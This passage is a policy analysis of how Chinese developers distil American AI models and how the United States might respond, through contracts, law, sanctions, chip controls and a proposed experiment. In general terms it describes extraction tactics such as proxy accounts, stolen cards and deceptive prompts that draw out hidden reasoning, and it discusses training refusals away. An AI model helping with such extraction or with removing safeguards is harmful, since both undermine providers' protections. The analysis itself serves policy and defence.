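The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers the gain from timing. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The institute argues that repeated cycles of distillation and release explain this better than independent innovation. It also argues that without distillation, America's lead might be far larger than seven months.

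A steady lag has other possible explanations. Chinese developers also learn from published research, from people who change jobs, and from knowing that a rival has made something work. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in abilities has stayed roughly constant because the gap in computing power has.

SCSP's chart complicates the argument further. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, though SCSP estimated the values by eye:

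| Date | American lead in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025 | About 3 |
| November 2025 | About 9 |

The lead was smallest when DeepSeek released R1, only a few months after the earliest collection in the agencies' account. It then grew during 2025, while the collection continued. Distillation could still have had a large benefit, since some collection may have started earlier and the lead might have grown faster without the collection. But the chart doesn't support the idea that the lead shrinks in proportion to the amount of distillation.

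A sudden loss of access would be more informative, and one may now be under way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This is the most direct evidence so far that blocking access slows a developer down, but it comes from one anonymous source, and large models are often late for other reasons. The same person expected new American limits on overseas computing power to delay the model further, possibly until 2027. Zhipu's progress had not stopped, since it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

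People familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power overseas. This is a forecast, but it suggests that losing computing power could delay a developer more than anyone has yet shown that losing a teacher model would.

### A comparison that would measure the gain

Measuring the gain directly would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's data and keeping everything else the same. CNAS describes this experiment and explains that outside analysts cannot run it because they lack the Chinese developer's base model, its training data and the answers it collected from the teacher, and because a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller version is possible, but its results would depend on several choices.

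Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, saved before any of the teacher's text enters training. Lambert says developers use such text in mid-training, the stage between initial training and fine-tuning, as well as in fine-tuning. An experiment that started from a finished Chinese model would miss any benefit the model had already gained from the teacher's text.

Comparing the distilled model with one that had no substitute for the teacher's data would exaggerate the gain, because a developer that lost access to the teacher would look for a substitute. The experiment therefore needs at least three versions of the model: one trained on its own correct solutions, one on solutions from the best available open-weight teacher, and one on solutions from the closed American teacher. How much the third version outperforms the second is the most relevant figure for a government or provider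 that wants to know what a successful block would achieve.

Researchers should give each version the same total computing power, including any used to make its own training data. They should report the price of the teacher's answers separately, because buying answers lets a developer use a provider's chips in place of its own.

**Later training.** As in a test of a defence, all versions should go through the same reinforcement learning until their scores level off. The experiment should use base models from more than one family, since the lasting benefit differed widely between families in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. It should also use several sizes, to see whether the benefit shrinks as models grow.

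Evaluators should write the hard test tasks after the training data is complete, so that none of the versions can have been trained on them. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse in general, so the tasks should cover both subjects that were in the teacher's data and subjects that were not.

The result should be a curve and not a single score. With invented figures, it might look like this:

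| Compute spent on later training | Success without the teacher | Success with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 12% | 30% |
| 3 units | 30% | 41% |
| 9 units | 41% | 46% |
| 27 units | 46% | 47% |

Here the teacher always cuts the compute the developer needs by two thirds. This raises the developer's success rate by 18 points if it has one unit of compute, but by only one point if it has 27. Distillation therefore looks decisive in the top row and marginal in the bottom row. The top rows matter more for a developer with few chips.

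An American laboratory could run this experiment with its own base model and teacher without breaking anyone's terms of service. The result would not give the exact gain for Moonshot or Alibaba, whose data and methods differ, but it could show whether a closed teacher saves a developer a tenth of its compute or nine tenths. We cannot reliably tell which from the present evidence.

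## Contracts, law and government measures

No American law forbids distillation as such. The Reuters review of Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne, describes it as legal and common outside China too. The provider's terms of service mainly determine what a customer may do with a model's answers. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, note that OpenAI and Google Cloud also offer customers official ways to distil their models.

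The American government has added little binding law so far. Of the new measures described below, only a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips restricts what companies can do, and it limits computing power rather than distillation. The rest are instructions to agencies, bills, and proposals to use existing powers.

### What a provider could claim in court

**Contract.** A developer that opens an account accepts the provider's terms, and it breaches them if it trains a competing model on the answers without permission. Breach of contract is the provider's simplest claim, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A company that buys recorded conversations from an intermediary, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may have no agreement with the provider covering them. A provider seeking damages would also have to show what the breach cost it, which is difficult when nobody outside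 the developer can measure how much the answers improved its model. Copyright law could be another obstacle. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had collected its users' public posts, partly because federal copyright law overrode X's terms. A distiller could make the same argument about a chatbot's answers.

**Trade secrets.** The federal trade-secret statute protects information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. It treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but it allows reverse engineering. Wildeford and Bearman compare distillation to a restaurant owner ordering a rival's dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. That comparison helps the developer accused of distillation, since studying a product one has bought is normally lawful. The provider's case is stronger if the developer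 lied to get access, and strongest if the developer used deceptive prompts to make the model write out reasoning that the provider encrypts. Visible answers are hardly secret, because the provider sells them. Wildeford and Bearman support sanctions but acknowledge that treating capabilities gathered from many answers as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

**Copyright.** American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a solution written by Claude may belong to nobody. It also protects wording but not methods. A student that learns from the teacher to put x = 1 in the f(40) problem, and then solves other equations in its own words, has copied nothing that copyright covers. A one-letter grade is too short to protect. Even if a court decided that a provider owned its model's text, it would still have to decide whether training on that text infringes copyright.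 American AI companies are themselves defending their right to train on other people's work.

**Computer access.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using information for a forbidden purpose does not by itself break this law if the person was entitled to obtain it. The ruling probably protects a paying customer who trains a rival model. It does not protect a developer that uses stolen access keys, and it may not protect one that returns under a false name after a ban. The court left open whether a limit on access counts under the Act if it exists only in a contract.

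*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House considers the computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes inadequate against large-scale distillation. Even sound claims under these statutes would be hard to enforce because most of the accused developers are in China. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the proxy services that resell access, since American courts may be able to reach some of them. A successful case could raise the price of access for every developer that relies on that service, and the model provider would not have to prove what any of them did with the answers.

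### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. It accuses foreign organisations, mostly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out what Kratsios promised. The administration would:

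- tell American AI companies about distillation attempts, including who was involved and how they worked;
- help the companies coordinate their defences;
- develop best practices with them;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign organisations accountable.

The memorandum imposes no penalty and makes nothing illegal. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI carried out part of the first and third promises. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

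Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls the promised actions reasonable but compares them with measures that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. Most of the collection described in Anthropic's September report took place after the memorandum, which supports this criticism. The warning may have led the developers to collect less, but it did not stop them.

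### Bills in Congress

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April 2026. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

The April text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

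1. It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
3. It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, structure and timing, from coordination between accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule. These signals also appear in ordinary business traffic, so officials would need to draw the inference carefully.

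The third condition is the most controversial because it requires no deception. A provider could change who counts as an attacker by rewriting its terms. 何 describes a proposal to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. The two definitions treat some cases very differently:

| Case | April text of H.R. 8283 | Fraud combined with extraction |
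|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer collects answers through hundreds of false accounts | Covered | Covered |
| A Canadian researcher openly buys answers and trains a small model on them, against the terms | Covered | Not covered |
| A foreign developer buys transcripts that a reseller recorded | Unclear, because the conditions concern querying | Covered only if the developer took part in the fraud |
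| An American start-up trains on a rival's answers, against the terms | Outside the penalties, which apply to foreign organisations | Not covered |
| Any company distils a Chinese open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered |

The bill covers the Canadian researcher because its "entities of concern" include any foreign person who attempts such an attack, wherever they live. Congress could easily narrow this definition, and the committee's amendments may have changed it.

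If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the networks that supply them with accounts. If the president signed it on 31 December, the deadline would be at the end of June 2027. The government would publish a list of attackers and then decide whether to restrict exports to them. 何 objects that the list could rest on AI companies' own accusations and reports a proposal that each entry include a public summary of the evidence. This would be a substantial improvement, because outsiders can check almost none of the existing accusations.

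The bill has not become law. In June, Huizenga offered an amendment to attach it to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The text runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the measures that have drawn most attention concern chips, so it is unclear whether it includes any of Huizenga's bill.

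In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one. An agreed definition would be useful because the companies, the agencies and Congress use different ones. Harrigan argues that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5% to 10% of what those companies spend. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, which suggests that distillation alone would not reduce spending that much.

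### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List is a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials normally refuse. Wildeford and Bearman want the department to add the developers accused of distillation. To list a developer, the department needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the developer is acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. It would not have to find a fingerprint in the developer's model or prove theft in court.

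A listing may do little about distillation. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, both for reasons other than distillation, and both are among the developers Anthropic accused of it in September 2026. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a listing takes away no access that a developer was entitled to. It may still make chips harder to get and discourage foreign business partners.

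Wildeford and Bearman also propose sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. This law requires the president to identify foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or economic stability. It also covers those who gave the theft significant support, which could include proxy services. The government made its first designations under the law on 24 February 2026, but using it against distillers depends on whether a model's capabilities are a trade secret, which is unresolved.

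The sanctions can cut a company off from financial transactions under American jurisdiction and bar its executives from travelling to the United States. That would hurt Alibaba, which does a lot of business abroad, more than a start-up that sells mainly in China. H.R. 8283 would avoid the trade-secret question by letting the president block an attacker's property under emergency economic powers. Just Security supports making this optional, because the president could then offer to withhold sanctions if a developer stops.

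Sanctions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed developers, and American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would not know which dealings were still legal. Sanctions on individual companies also cannot easily stop abilities from spreading through Chinese open-weight models. If Moonshot publishes a model that learned from Claude, every other developer can download it and use it as a teacher.

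### Restricting computing power

Uren considers chip controls the most effective tool the United States has, and criticises Kratsios for leaving them out of the memorandum. As evidence, Uren says DeepSeek's V4 model was significantly delayed because the company first tried to train it on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's.

Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Previously, a Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing any. The delays expected at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest the rule may slow developers down considerably. They may also learn to get more out of less computing power. According to The Business Times, Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters,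 match models about three to four times its size.

Congress is considering further limits on chip exports to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders agreed to put three chip-export bills into the defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The government currently allows sales to China of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, confirm that the text released on 8 December contains three chip measures and say that the House could vote on it within days. The measures remain proposals until both houses pass the bill and the president signs it.

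The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes lawmakers' support for the export-control package to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive and doubts about whether the company's leadership had followed export rules, so distillation was not the main reason the package moved forward.

### Sharing information between competitors

Providers can more easily find a collector who spreads requests across several of them if they share information. Antitrust law makes them cautious about sharing, because competitors can use shared information to fix prices or agree on whom to serve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have coordinated to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed.

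Courts would probably judge such sharing under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A narrow exchange of information about stolen payment cards or the methods used to extract hidden reasoning would probably be lawful. Company lawyers would still have to assess each exchange separately, which is slow compared with a collector who can move to a new pool of accounts within days.

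In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information, and Congress put a similar protection into law in 2015. Just Security recommends the same two steps for information about distillation, starting with agency guidance. H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel between companies and the government, but it would not protect exchanges between the companies themselves.

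Any such protection should limit what companies share, because most of the accounts a detector flags may belong to honest customers. If providers pooled their lists of flagged accounts and acted on them automatically, a business wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to all the leading models. Sharing attack methods and confirmed cases of fraud is much less risky than sharing lists of flagged accounts.

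### China's position

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American advisory on 9 September and threatened to retaliate. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, a spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese AI companies.

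Chinese officials were less confrontational in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting in cases of theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitment. It is unclear whether distillation counts as theft under American law, so the offer may mean little. But both governments accept that the technique itself is legitimate, so an agreement limited to false identities and stolen payment cards might be possible.

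The Chinese government encourages distillation for use in the country's large manufacturing sector, where a factory that wants a small model to inspect parts can distill one from a Chinese teacher. This policy makes a general crackdown on distillation in China unlikely. But researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who distilled OpenAI's o1 warned that too much distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

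### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

American officials also argue that distillation is dangerous because it copies a model's abilities without its protections. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns let foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they produce, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Wildeford and Bearman make a similar argument but give no test results to support it.

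The argument is partly true, because a hosted model's safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and replies, and a student does not acquire these by training on the answers. But the model's own refusals of dangerous requests appear in its text. Solutions to programming problems contain few refusals, so a student trained only on them may not learn to refuse. One trained on a broader set of answers could learn the teacher's refusals along with its style. If Anthropic is right about why DeepSeek collected harmless ways to answer questions about dissidents, DeepSeek was using distillation to add restrictions to its model.

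A model trained without an outside teacher would also lack these protections until its developer added them, and the developer can give either model the same safety training or leave it out. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can try to train the refusals away, whether or not the model was distilled. Distillation therefore makes misuse more dangerous mainly by making the student more capable. Anthropic's experiments on dangerous abilities support the concern about capability, but they do not show that distillation removes safeguards.

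The three-way comparison proposed earlier for measuring the gain could also test this claim. Researchers would give all three versions of the model identical safety training, then compare how often each refuses harmful requests and how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the refusals. If the version trained on the closed American teacher did no worse than the other two on both measures, the government would have little reason to treat lost safeguards as a harm specific to distilling American models.

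Wildeford and Bearman also worry about how American companies will respond. Some companies decide whether a model is safe to release by how much risk it adds to what is already available. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards raises that baseline, so an American company could use it to justify releasing a riskier model. This could happen, but the release would be the American company's choice, and a stricter release policy would prevent it.

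### Double standards and open research

American AI companies trained their models partly on other people's text. Media organisations, artists and other creators are suing several of them for training on their work without permission or payment, as Johnson notes in the article on the AI Cyber Defense Act. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's accusation of a double standard has some force, because a company that defends its own training on copyrighted books will struggle to argue that nobody may train on its chatbot's answers.

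The comparison does not excuse false identities or stolen access keys. A developer that pays with someone else's card has committed fraud, regardless of how OpenAI or Anthropic used books. This is another reason to base penalties on deception. A law against fraudulent access would not require the government to decide who owns a model's answers, and it could apply to both American and Chinese companies.

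Rules that depend on terms of service could also discourage research. To test whether reasoning summaries protect commercial models, Javaheri and colleagues had to train student models on those models' output. A foreign university that did the same without permission would meet the definition in the April text of H.R. 8283. Even if the government never pursued the university, its lawyers could advise against the work. 何 reports calls for an explicit exemption for safety research and open-source development. Without one, outsiders would find it harder to check providers' claims about their own defences.

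### What each measure reaches

A developer that wants to improve a model with another company's teacher needs access to the teacher, useful text or grades from it, and enough computing power for later training. The measures affect these to very different degrees:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Fraudulent access | Copied text | Teacher's grades | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
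| Terms of service | In force | Provider can close accounts | Covers account holders, perhaps not buyers of transcripts | Can forbid use for training, but it is hard to prove | No effect |
| Computer-fraud law | In force | Strong against stolen keys, uncertain otherwise | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Trade-secret law | In force; use against distillation unsettled | Deception strengthens a claim | Mainly hidden reasoning | Doubtful | No effect |
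| Copyright | In force; use against distillation unsettled | No effect | Weak | Almost none | No effect |
| NSTM-4 | In force within the government | Helps providers detect it | Indirect | Indirect | No effect |
| H.R. 8283 | Proposed | Covered | Covered if the querying meets a condition | Covered in principle | Indirect, through export limits |
| Listing developers for distillation | Proposed; the power exists | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Restricts exports to the developer |
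| Trade-secret sanctions | Proposed for distillation; the power exists | Could reach resellers | Depends on the trade-secret question | Doubtful | Indirect |
| Remote-access rule | In force | No effect | No effect | No effect | Direct |
| Three chip bills | Proposed | No effect | No effect | No effect | Direct |

Grading a student model's outputs is the hardest use of a teacher model to police. A provider can forbid it and Congress can include it in a statutory definition, but a grade contains almost nothing that can be protected as property, and it leaves little trace in the student model. In practice, legal action can mainly target the false accounts used to obtain the grades.

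Limits on computing power work whether a developer uses a teacher's text, its grades or no teacher at all. A developer therefore cannot easily get around them by changing its method of distillation, but they also affect developers that have never distilled an American model. They may make distillation more attractive, since a teacher helps most when a developer has few chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, describes distillation as a way around chip controls. If that is right, tightening chip controls without acting against fraudulent access would increase demand for stolen and resold accounts.
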